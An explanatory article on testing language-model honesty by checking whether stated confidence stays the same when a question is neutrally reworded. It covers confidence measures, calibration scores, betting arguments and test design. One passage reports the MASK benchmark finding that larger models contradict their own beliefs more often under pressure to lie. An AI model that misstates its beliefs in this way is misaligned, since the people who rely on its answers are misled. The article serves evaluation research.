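# Testing a language model's honesty by whether its stated confidence survives rewording

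## What a model's confidence is and how it can be read

A large language model is a program that answers questions by predicting text. When asked, it will also state a probability that its answer is right. People use that number to decide which answers to check and which to act on, but it may or may not reflect any uncertainty inside the model. One easy test is to reword the question and see whether the number changes.

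In an invented example, a tester puts the same question to a model in three wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and asks for a probability each time.

| Wording | Answer | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| In which year did the Suez Canal open? | 1869 | 90% |
| What year was it when the Suez Canal opened? | 1869 | 80% |
| The Suez Canal opened in what year? | 1869 | 65% |

All three answers give the same correct date, and all three wordings contain the same information about it. So either the model has one degree of uncertainty about the date and at least two of these numbers misstate it, or it has no settled degree of uncertainty. To pass the test, a model only has to give numbers that agree, apart from the variation a tester would see by repeating a single wording, so the tester doesn't need an answer key. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, count that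 as an advantage where correctness is expensive or hard to judge, as with ambiguous questions or ones whose answer changes over time.

### How a model produces probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.95. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It can always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls this. At 1, the software draws from the unchanged probabilities, and at 0, decoding is greedy.

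Training gives some reason to expect these probabilities to reflect how often the model is right. In the first stage, developers adjust the model to give high probability to whatever token comes next in a huge body of text. If the model were 70% confident on a class of questions but right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would improve its training score. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training should already have made such an easy improvement. Models at this stage ("base" models) do tend to have well-calibrated token probabilities.

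The chat models most people use have gone through further training, often reinforcement learning on human ratings. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) explains that this training shifts probability towards the answers raters prefer, whether or not the resulting probabilities match how often those answers are right.

### Four readings of the same answer

**Stated confidence** is the confidence the model writes out, such as the number in the table above. A tester can request it together with the answer or in a second message. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a second message and has the model reply with only a number between 0 and 1. Tian and colleagues instead had models choose from a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and converted the phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people.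 The model generates "90%" token by token, just as it generated "1869", and nothing in the mechanism forces the stated 90% to match the probabilities from which it generated "1869".

**Token-level confidence** is calculated directly from those probabilities. If the model splits "1869" into the tokens "186" and "9" and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the whole string has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Longer answers tend to get smaller products simply because they have more tokens, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85. Software usually reports the logarithms of these probabilities ("log-probabilities" or "logprobs"), where 0 means certainty and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens.

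The figure 0.72 is the probability of a string of characters, but the tester wants to know how confident the model is in the date. "1869", "It opened in 1869" and "November 1869" split the probability between them, although they are consistent answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that when a claim has many paraphrases, each can have a low probability even if the model is confident in the claim. Multiple-choice questions avoid this because a single letter stands for each answer. The value also depends on the text before the answer, which is one reason studies disagree about whether stated or token-level confidence is the better guide.

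An answer's probability is also harder to interpret as confidence when the model reasons before answering. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), vision-language models reasoned and answered over several rounds, with the earlier rounds left in view. After a single round, the log-probability of the answer moved close to zero, which means the probability was close to 1. Once a model's reasoning has concluded "1869", the model will give "1869" a very high probability as the next thing to write, however weak the reasoning was.

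**P(True)** is the probability a model gives to an answer being true. The tester shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "True". If "True" gets 0.60 and "False" gets 0.15, with the rest going to irrelevant tokens, the usual normalisation gives 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This avoids the paraphrase problem because the verdict is a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that without worked examples in the prompt, models gave values near 50% for typical answers and were poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration, and showing the model several of its own sampled answers made it better at judging any one of them. Some studies with access only to a model's text use "P(True)" for a probability the model writes out, which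 is a form of stated confidence.

**Sampled confidence** is measured by how often the model gives an answer, not by the confidence it states. If we ask the first wording ten times at temperature 1, and seven answers amount to 1869, two to 1859 (the year digging began) and one to 1871, the sampled confidence in 1869 is 7/10, or 70%. The difficulty is deciding which answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) set out a procedure of sampling answers, grouping those that entail each other, and computing the entropy over the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are. For these ten answers the entropy is about 0.80 in natural-log units; it would be 0 if all ten agreed.

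The grouping can go wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, and so counted an unimportant difference as uncertainty. The method also can't detect errors a model makes every time. A model that had learned the wrong year and always answered 1859 would have a sampled confidence of 100%. Ten samples also give an imprecise estimate. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, more than half the spread in the table of stated probabilities.

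### Which readings need access

Stated and sampled confidence can be measured from the model's text alone. Token-level confidence and P(True) require token probabilities, which the survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classes as "white-box" information, along with hidden states and parameters. But a company can provide these probabilities without releasing the model. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the log-probability of each output token and of up to five likely alternatives.

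Access to log-probabilities has become less dependable. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the newest release in several families of closed models makes methods based on log-probabilities impossible. Seven of the nine models tested for *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) did not expose them. As of September 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* listed the request for log-probabilities as "ignored". In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that several GPT-5-series models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, while an error message for the series stated that reasoning models do not support them.

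Tian and colleagues approximated P(True) for closed models by repeatedly sampling answers to the true-or-false question and counting them, which requires more calls. Many other text-only methods exist, but none is a safe default. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 of them on four models and found that no method was best throughout.

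### Scoring confidence against the truth

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of many answers together. If a model correctly answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, that single answer is compatible with good calibration whether the model stated 90%, 80% or 65% confidence.

An invented set of twenty answers illustrates the three usual scores. The model gives 90% confidence to ten answers, seven of which are right, and 60% to the other ten, six of which are right.

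- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the ECE is 0.10. Lower is better.
- **The Brier score** squares the gap between confidence and outcome for each answer, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squares. A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81; at 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 4.90, and dividing by twenty gives 0.245. Lower is better.
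- **AUROC** is the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. Thirteen right and seven wrong answers make 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher number in 28 pairs and ties in 45, so the AUROC is (28 + 22.5) / 91 ≈ 0.55. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

ECE values from different papers are not always comparable because the papers calculate ECE differently. Kadavath and colleagues divide answers into ten groups of equal size, Kim and Kang use ten confidence ranges of equal width, and Tian and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

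ECE can also give good scores to useless estimators. In a simulation with 100,000 questions, Xia and colleagues included an estimator that output 50% for everything. Half the answers were right, so its ECE was a perfect 0.00, though its AUROC of 0.50 was no better than chance. A second estimator reported only how hard each question was and ignored the answer. It scored 0.01 on ECE, 0.17 on Brier and 0.83 on AUROC, which would look respectable. Both estimators would also pass a rewording test, because their outputs don't change with the phrasing.

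Conversely, a method may be well calibrated and still fluctuate with the prompt, as Xia and colleagues warn. For example, a model could answer 100 questions in two wordings, with the same answers both times.

| Questions | Right | Confidence, wording A | Confidence, wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 90% | 90% |
| 25 | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| 25 | 20 | 60% | 90% |
| 25 | 10 | 60% | 60% |

In either wording, the model gives 50 answers 90% confidence, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 answers 60% confidence, and 30 of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore zero for both wordings. Yet the confidence changes by 30 points on half the questions when the wording changes, so a good calibration score can't replace the rewording test.

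### Accurate, calibrated, honest

A model is accurate if its answers are right, and calibrated if its confidence matches how often they are right. It is honest if its statements match its beliefs. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

A model that is right 30% of the time and always states 30% confidence is calibrated but not very accurate. Improving one property does not necessarily improve the other. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) described networks whose calibration got worse even as they made fewer classification errors, and Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

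A model's honesty depends on whether its statements match its own beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured a model's belief by asking it neutral questions several times, then checked whether it contradicted that belief under pressure to lie. A model that faithfully reports a false belief counts as inaccurate but honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a benchmark of correct answers would have been a poor measure of honesty.

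Calibration is also a poor measure of honesty. Lin and colleagues note that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Its stated probabilities would then match how often its answers are right, but not its own confidence. A model can also be honest but overconfident, if it represents the wrong year as nearly certain and reports that. Ren and colleagues call a statement a lie only if it is also intended to make someone believe the falsehood, and giving three different percentages for the Suez Canal is not evidence of that intent.

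### Origins

The rewording test combines research on paraphrase with research on confidence. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "originally aired on" and "premiered on", and checked whether a model filled the gap with the same name each time. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, models from 2018 and 2019, did so for 50% to 61% of pairs, while a baseline that always gave the most common answer was perfectly consistent but right 23% of the time. Lin and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to write a confidence next to its answers to arithmetic problems, which to their knowledge was the first time a model had expressed calibrated uncertainty in words. Its stated confidence had a lower mean squared error than token-level confidence on new questions with several right answers (0.22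 against 0.37), but a higher one on multiplication and division (0.16 against 0.10). Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), tested it on models of up to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger models generally judged their own answers better. Tian and colleagues (2023) then showed that chat models could state usable probabilities with no special training. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for its sampled confidence, which they called the model's conditional probability and estimated from ten sampled answers grouped by meaning.

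## Which rewordings should leave confidence unchanged

A model's confidence that an answer is true should stay the same when a rewording preserves the question's meaning and gives the model the same evidence, because the truth of the answer doesn't depend on phrasing. For example, a model should be equally confident that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 however a tester phrases the question. Some rewordings that look harmless change the meaning or the evidence, and then a change in confidence may be right.

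### Confidence belongs to a class of questions

Matta, Naphade and Zou put the argument formally in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They start by sorting questions into classes with the same meaning. "In which year did the Suez Canal open?" and "The Suez Canal opened in what year?" belong to one class, written [x]. They sort answers in the same way, so "1869" and "It opened in 1869" share a class, [y]. Next they consider all the ways the world might be, as far as the model knows, and give each a probability. The canal opened in 1869 in some of these possible worlds, and in 1859 or 1871 in others. The model's confidence is the total probability of the worlds in which its answer is correct:

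c([x], [y]) = P(the correct answer to [x] is [y])

If the worlds where the date is 1869 have a total probability of 0.8, the confidence is 0.8 however the question is worded or the date is written. The function takes classes as inputs, so the wording can't affect the confidence.

Put this way, invariance is true by definition. The substantive claim is that a number that varies within a class can't be the probability that the answer is true. The three researchers use such a function as a standard, without assuming that a model contains one, and test whether the model's numbers could have come from it. If two wordings yield different numbers, the researchers count that as a failure of the method used to read the model's confidence, though a model with no settled belief would produce the same pattern.

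The definition requires equal confidence in the same answer, but a model may change its answer as well as its confidence. Suppose it answers "1869" with 90% confidence under one wording and "1859" with 65% under another. The 25-point gap doesn't measure a change in confidence, because the two numbers are about different dates. To measure the change, the tester has to ask for the model's confidence in 1869 under the second wording and compare it with the original 90%. Even without that number, the two responses are inconsistent, because the probabilities of incompatible answers can't add up to more than 100%.

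### The betting argument

The usual argument that an agent's confidence should fit a single set of probabilities is that otherwise the agent can lose money for certain. This argument, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, treats confidence as the fair price of a bet. An agent that is 90% sure of a claim should be willing to pay $0.90 for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, or to sell the bet at that price.

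Suppose the agent's confidence in 1869 is 90% under one wording and 60% under another. Someone sells it the bet under the first wording and buys the same bet back under the second.

| Agent's trade | The canal opened in 1869 | It opened in another year |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet at $0.90 | +$0.10 | −$0.90 |
| Sells the bet at $0.60 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |
| Total | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |

The agent loses 30 cents whatever the truth is, and the other party doesn't need to know anything about canals.

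*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) works out the guaranteed profit for a different kind of market, in which a trader earns money by moving the quoted probabilities and the payment follows a logarithmic score. The trader moves both probabilities to one common value. The best common value is the average of the two in log-odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). For 90% and 60%, the odds are 9 and 1.5. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of about 3.7, or a probability of 79%. The guaranteed profit is

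−2 log(√(0.90 × 0.60) + √(0.10 × 0.40)) ≈ 0.13

in natural-log units. Unlike the simple bet, this measure gives more weight to gaps near certainty. A shift from 90% to 99% is worth about 0.05 to the trader, and a shift from 46% to 55% only about 0.008, though both are nine points. That seems right for a confidence test, because 99% implies one error in a hundred and 90% implies ten.

A chatbot's stated probabilities should be consistent even if it doesn't bet and can't remember in one conversation what it stated in another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* compares the lack of memory to a person giving probabilities for "rain" and for "rain and cold" in separate conversations, who still shouldn't rate the second as more likely than the first. And although the chatbot doesn't bet, the people who use its confidence often act on it much as they would on a price. If a company sends every answer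 below 70% to a human checker, the same answer about the canal goes to the checker under one wording and straight to the customer under another.

However, an agent can price bets correctly and still be sure to lose money. An investor who buys a share at $90, reads bad news and sells at $60 has lost $30 whatever happens next, but may have priced the share correctly both times. The betting argument only counts against an agent that sets two prices for the same bet on the same evidence. It is weaker when the agent couldn't reasonably have noticed that the bets were the same.

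### Neutral and loaded rewordings

A **neutral rewording** keeps the meaning of a question and adds no information relevant to the answer. A **loaded rewording** also conveys an opinion, a presupposition or a hint about the answer. For example, "The Suez Canal opened in what year?" is neutral, while "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1859. In which year did it open?" and "The Suez Canal opened in 1859, didn't it?" are loaded.

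All three versions ask about the same fact, but in the loaded ones the user's belief is evidence. How much it should change the model's confidence depends on how much more often such users name a date when it is right than when it is wrong. For example, a model with 80% confidence in 1869 and 20% in 1859 has odds of 4 to 1 in favor of 1869.

| User who names 1859 | How much likelier the user is to name 1859 if it is right | New odds for 1869 | New confidence in 1869 |
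|---|---|---|---|
| Is guessing at random | No likelier | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Has a vague memory of the date | 2 times | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Is a historian of the canal | 8 times | 1 to 2 | 33% |

A model whose confidence dropped from 80% to 67% after hearing from the second user would be responding correctly, but a tester who had classed the user's sentence as a paraphrase would mark the drop as a failure. A loaded rewording therefore can't test stability, though it can test whether the model gives the user's view the right weight if the tester has some estimate of how reliable the user is.

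Some hints contain no opinion. A list of options (1859, 1869 or 1879) is evidence that the right answer is among them. Suppose the model gave 1869 a probability of 80%, 1859 15%, and years outside the list 5%. If it then assumes the answer is on the list, its confidence in 1869 should rise to 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84%. Turning an open question into a multiple-choice one can therefore change how confident the model should be, even if the rest of the wording stays the same.

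Arguably no wording is perfectly neutral, but the clues it gives about the year a canal opened are weak, and could justify a shift of one or two percentage points at most. A question phrased like a pub quiz might suggest a trick, and careless spelling might suggest that the user has confused two canals. Neither clue explains a fall from 90% to 65%.

### Ambiguous and difficult wordings

"In which year did the Suez Canal start?" could refer to the start of digging, in 1859, or of traffic, in 1869. Suppose a model is 95% sure that traffic began in 1869 and thinks there is a 60% chance that the user means traffic. Its confidence that "1869" is the answer the user wants should be 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. This is lower than 95% only because the model is unsure what the user means; it is still just as sure when traffic began.

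The formal definition doesn't cover doubt about what the user meant. Its possible worlds differ only in when the canal opened, and it assumes the questions have already been sorted into classes. In practice the tester has to sort them, and small changes of meaning can add up. "Opened" is close to "entered service", which is close to "was completed", which is close to "was dug", but a canal can be dug and opened in different years. The tester can avoid this drift by comparing each rewording with the original question rather than with the previous rewording.

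A question can also have only one meaning and still be hard to read, such as "Of which year is it not untrue that the Suez Canal failed to open in any other?" If a model is 90% confident when asked plainly, but has one chance in ten of misreading this version and then giving a wrong year, its confidence in its own answer should fall to 81%. Its confidence in the statement "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" should stay at 90%, because the rewording gives no evidence about when the canal opened. Asking for "the probability that your answer is correct" measures only the model's confidence in its answer. To measure its confidence in the statement, a tester can ask how likely the plain statement is to be true.

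Misreading affects people's probability judgements too. Psychologists have found that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the different pathways to it and the probability of each. Over six experiments, *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* traced at least part of this effect to a small proportion of participants who gave very low judgements, and found that some participants didn't know the outcome's total probability. The effect shrank when the researchers helped participants understand the information. By analogy, a high average shift in a rewording test could come from a few sentences that the model misread rather than a general bias, which is a reason to look at the individual questions.

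### Equivalences that take work to see

Mathematics has many pairs of questions that must have the same answer but don't look alike. "Is 2,021 a prime number?" and "Is 43 × 47 a prime number?" are equivalent because 43 × 47 = 2,021. The second is much easier, since it shows the factors. Someone without a calculator could reasonably be 60% sure that 2,021 is prime and certain that 43 × 47 is not.

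A perfect reasoner would give both questions the same answer with the same confidence, and the betting argument applies to anyone who doesn't. But failing to do so is a sign of limited ability and has little to do with misreporting one's uncertainty. A test of honesty should therefore use rewordings that a competent reader recognises as equivalent at a glance. A tester can check this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether the two questions must have the same answer. If the model says yes but still gives them 90% and 65%, the difference can't be excused as a failure to see that the questions are equivalent.

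### How people's probabilities depend on wording

People also give different probabilities to different descriptions of one event. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions and not to the events themselves. On this theory, a person weighs the evidence that comes to mind for a description (its "support", s) against the support for the alternative:

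judged probability = s(description) / (s(description) + s(alternative))

Listing the cases a description covers, which psychologists call unpacking, can increase its support. For example, if "death by accident" had a support of 2 and all other causes had 8, its judged probability would be 2/10, or 20%. "Death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event, but the list might raise its support to 3 and its judged probability to 3/11, or 27%.

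*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports a test of the theory on 59 junior doctors at Stanford. The doctors read a description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, of ectopic pregnancy and of "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Each doctor's probabilities had to add up to 100%.

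| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Everything except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy | 50% | 69% |

The patient was the same, and the last row covers the same diagnoses in both lists. Spelling some of them out raised the estimate for that row by 19 points and cut the estimate for gastroenteritis by about half.

One could defend the doctors by supposing that the long list reminded them of diagnoses they had overlooked. In that case the two groups were working from different information. A second experiment makes this harder to believe as a general explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians, and asked each of them for the probability of one outcome:

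- dying in hospital (average estimate 14%)
- leaving hospital but dying within a year (26%)
- living for one to ten years (55%)
- living for more than ten years (69%)

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, but their average estimated probabilities add up to 164%. Any doctor knows that a patient who doesn't live ten years lives for less. The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students who judged the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay gave 78% on average, and those who judged his chance of dying there gave 21%, for a total of 99%.

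Another defence is that a doctor might treat the question itself as evidence, assuming that nobody would ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely. If so, these would be loaded rewordings, and the doctors would have been right to respond to them. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the effect. But they point out that the physicians in the heart-attack experiment knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, and that in non-medical studies the effect persisted when participants knew that the experimenters had picked the event at random. Someone testing a language model could use the same control by telling the model that a date in the question was drawn at random.

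Unpacking can also leave judgements unchanged or lower them. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students about events such as whether Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. The average estimate for plain descriptions of this kind was 56.2%. When the question named a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), the average was essentially unchanged at 57.3%. When it named an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"), the average fell to 44.6%, although the category was the same. Just reading the word "horses" in a list beforehand had no effect. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found no change with typical examples and a fall with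 untypical ones, which the original support theory can't explain. Because the effect of adding examples to a question has no fixed direction, a tester has no simple way to correct for it.

### Common or excusable

These experiments show that wording effects are common among people, including experts, but not that the effects are justified. Support theory is meant to describe how people judge, not to set a standard for how they should. Redelmeier and colleagues call the neglect of unlisted possibilities a source of error and suggest ways for doctors to reduce it. The error can also affect medical decisions. In another of their experiments, 32% of students recommended a brain scan for a patient with a headache after reading a list of five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% when the same case mentioned only sinusitis.

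The best case for excusing some variation comes from *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020). They suggest that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases and counting how often the event happens. Someone judging the chance of knocking a coconut off its stand at a fair might picture one successful throw, which gives a raw estimate of 100%. A sensible person pulls that estimate towards the middle because the sample is so small. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count gives 2/3.

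This correction makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can also make them inconsistent with each other. From the single successful throw, the person gets 2/3 for "the ball hits the coconut", 2/3 for "it hits the coconut and knocks it off" and 1/3 for "it hits the coconut and doesn't knock it off". The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues argue that someone who works from a few fresh samples each time can't generally be consistent anyway, so the gain in accuracy is worth the inconsistency.

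That is a good defence of some inconsistencies, but it does little to excuse a model that fails a rewording test. The correction turns the same sample into the same estimate whatever the wording. Two wordings get different estimates only because the person draws a new sample for each, and a new sample would also produce a different estimate if someone repeated the first question. So the defence covers only the noise floor, which is the variation in confidence when a tester repeats an identical prompt. A wording might also influence which cases come to mind, which is how Zhu and colleagues explain some effects of unpacking. But then at least one of the two samples is unrepresentative, and the estimate based on it is biased.

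The human results are also a poor match for the rewording test. In most of these experiments, different people judged the different descriptions, so the results compare group averages rather than two answers from the same person. The descriptions differed in how much detail they listed, and none of the studies tested a change as small as the one from "In which year did it open?" to "It opened in what year?" Their results therefore give no reason to expect a large shift between those two questions.

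### A table of permitted changes

Three of the changes a tester might make need some explanation first.

Changing the response scale should not change a model's stated confidence beyond rounding. A model that gives 0.9 on one scale should give 90% on another. If it has to choose from five phrases, two slightly different probabilities may get the same phrase or adjacent ones, so the tester should compare the ranges that the phrases cover. Changing the scale does not remove people's inconsistencies. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants gave probabilities for diagnoses that added up to more than 100% on both verbal and numerical scales.

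Translation keeps the meaning only if the words match. The French "billion" means a million million, a thousand times the usual English billion. The language of a question can also be evidence of where the user lives, which affects the right answer to "What number do I call in an emergency?" And a model may read one language less well than another, which justifies lower confidence in its own answer but not in a statement it has understood.

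A model's confidence should stay the same when an answer is reworded without changing its claim. If the question is when the Suez Canal opened, "1869" and "It opened in 1869" should get the same confidence. "17 November 1869" is a stronger claim, since the canal could have opened on another day that year. Confidence in the full date can therefore be lower than confidence in the year, but it should not be higher.

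In the table, "hold still" means that confidence should change by no more than the noise floor.

| Change | Example | Confidence should | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, same task | "Give the probability that you are right" becomes "How likely is it that you are right?" | Hold still | Both ask for the same quantity |
| Instruction, more work | Adding "Reason step by step first" | Be free to move | The reasoning may turn up grounds for or against the answer |
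| Question, neutral rewording | "The Suez Canal opened in what year?" | Hold still | Compare confidence in the same answer |
| Question, ambiguous or hard to read | "In which year did the Suez Canal start?" | Be free to move | Only confidence in the model's own answer; confidence in a plain statement should hold still |
| Question, opposite meaning | "Is it true that it opened in 1869?" becomes "Is it false?" | Move | 90% for "true" should become 10% for "false" |
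| Answer's spelling | "1869" becomes "It opened in 1869" | Hold still | For stated confidence and P(True); the probability of the string itself may change |
| Answer's precision | "1869" becomes "17 November 1869" | Be free to fall | It should never rise |
| Response scale | 0.9 becomes 90% or "very likely" | Hold still | Within the rounding of the coarser scale |
| Language | English becomes French | Hold still for a plain statement | Confidence in the model's own answer may move if it reads one language less well |
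| User's stated opinion | "I think it was 1859" | Be free to move | Only as far as the user's reliability justifies |
| User's stated expertise, no opinion | "I'm a historian" | Hold still | The remark is no evidence for any particular date |
| User's stated expertise, with an opinion | "I'm a historian of the canal, and it was 1859" | Move | Further than for a novice with the same opinion, if the claim to expertise is believable |

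## Running the test and scoring the result

To run the rewording test, a tester asks a model for its confidence in one answer under several neutral rewordings and measures how much its stated confidence varies. The tester also repeats an identical prompt to see how much of that variation is noise, and asks about different answers to see whether the model's stated confidence can change at all.

### Choosing the questions

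The questions should range from ones the model finds easy to ones it usually gets wrong. Easy questions alone will make a model look stable, because a model that is nearly certain of every answer has little room to change its confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam on which they scored only 16% to 29%. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. On four easier question sets, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token-level confidence, or better, so a tester who used only those sets would have missed the overconfidence.

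To compute AUROC, the tester also needs an answer key and a mix of right and wrong answers. A few hundred questions are enough to detect a gross failure. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) screened seven models on 524 trivia questions to see whether their confidence was usable at all. The verdict for each of the 14 combinations of model and response format was the same on random halves of the questions. Ranking two models whose stability scores differ by a hundredth would take many more questions.

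### Writing the rewordings

A tester can reword the question, the instruction for answering it, or the request for confidence. It is best to change only one of these at a time, so that the tester can tell which change affected the stated confidence. Rewording the question best matches real use, where people ask the same thing in different ways, but it is also the most likely to change the meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) gives a thorough example, with 30 paraphrases of each question that add no hints, along with variants of the instruction and several decoding settings. Rewording the instruction ("Answer the question" becomes "Provide an answer to the question") is safer and takes less work because the same few variants fit every question, but it is a weaker test.

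*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Even a change within those limits can affect how well a model does the task. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text it applied to, their five models' accuracy at classifying single sentences fell by 6 to 47 percentage points. A model that loses that much accuracy should also state lower confidence in its answers, so a tester should check accuracy under each wording before treating a change in confidence as a failure.

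Another model can write paraphrases in seconds, but they may make the test too easy. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase benchmark questions. The most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.38 points, while the most harmful kind of word-level change, such as a typo, lowered it by 6.49. Models may be robust to paraphrase, but Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a model's rewriting standardises the language and makes questions easier. But the same paraphrases lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.66 points. Paraphrases written by people take longer to collect but are likely to be more varied.

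### Checking that the meaning is the same

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains all the information needed to reach it. A judge model checked 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts checked 35 examples of each of the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the changed prompt still contained all the crucial information.

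That criterion is adequate for testing accuracy but too loose for testing confidence. "I think it was 1859, but in which year did the Suez Canal open?" has the same correct answer as the original question and loses no information, but it is a loaded rewording because it suggests an answer. So the judge also needs to check whether the new wording adds any clue about the answer.

A judge model can check every rewording, but it may share the tested model's misreadings, especially if the two are related. People are slower, so they might check a sample. The sample should include rewordings that produced small shifts in confidence as well as large ones, because otherwise the tester would remove faulty rewordings only where they counted against the model. The people checking shouldn't see the confidence scores.

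### Fixing the answer or letting it vary

Rewording a question often changes a model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models chose at least two different answers across paraphrases of the same multiple-choice question in 15% to 30% of cases. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models frequently answered an original question correctly but failed on a rephrasing, and in many cases did the reverse.

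If the tester fixes the answer, the model gives its confidence in "1869" under every wording, even if it would have answered differently, so the tester can compare all the numbers directly. But the model then sees a proposed answer, which it may treat as a hint. The tester also may not be able to get token-level confidence for a fixed answer, because some companies don't provide the probability of text that the model didn't generate.

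If the tester lets the answer vary between wordings, the test matches what a user would see, but the confidence scores may refer to different answers. A good compromise is to let the model answer freely first and record how often its answers agree. The tester then takes the most common answer and asks for the model's confidence in it under every wording. This roughly doubles the number of requests.

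### Asking for confidence

The tester should make each request in a fresh conversation, since a model that can see its earlier number may just repeat it. When the tester rewords the question, the request for confidence must stay the same. For token-level confidence, the tester also has to read the probabilities at the same place in the response each time.

Confidence stated as a percentage is easier to analyse than a phrase such as "very likely", though models use only a few of the available values. Phrases are closer to ordinary speech, but they are coarse and can interfere with the task. When Cacioli asked for one of ten phrases instead of a percentage, the accuracy of five models fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5%. That particular prompt seems to have stopped them from answering the questions properly.

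Some responses won't contain a usable number, and how often this happens can depend on the wording. When Karmakar and Chatterjee tested Mistral-7B on a sentiment task, only 0.2% of its responses to one paraphrase gave a readable confidence. Averaged over all wordings and tasks, the rate would have been 60% to 70%, which would have hidden this failure. They reported the rate separately for each wording and left out any combination below 80%.

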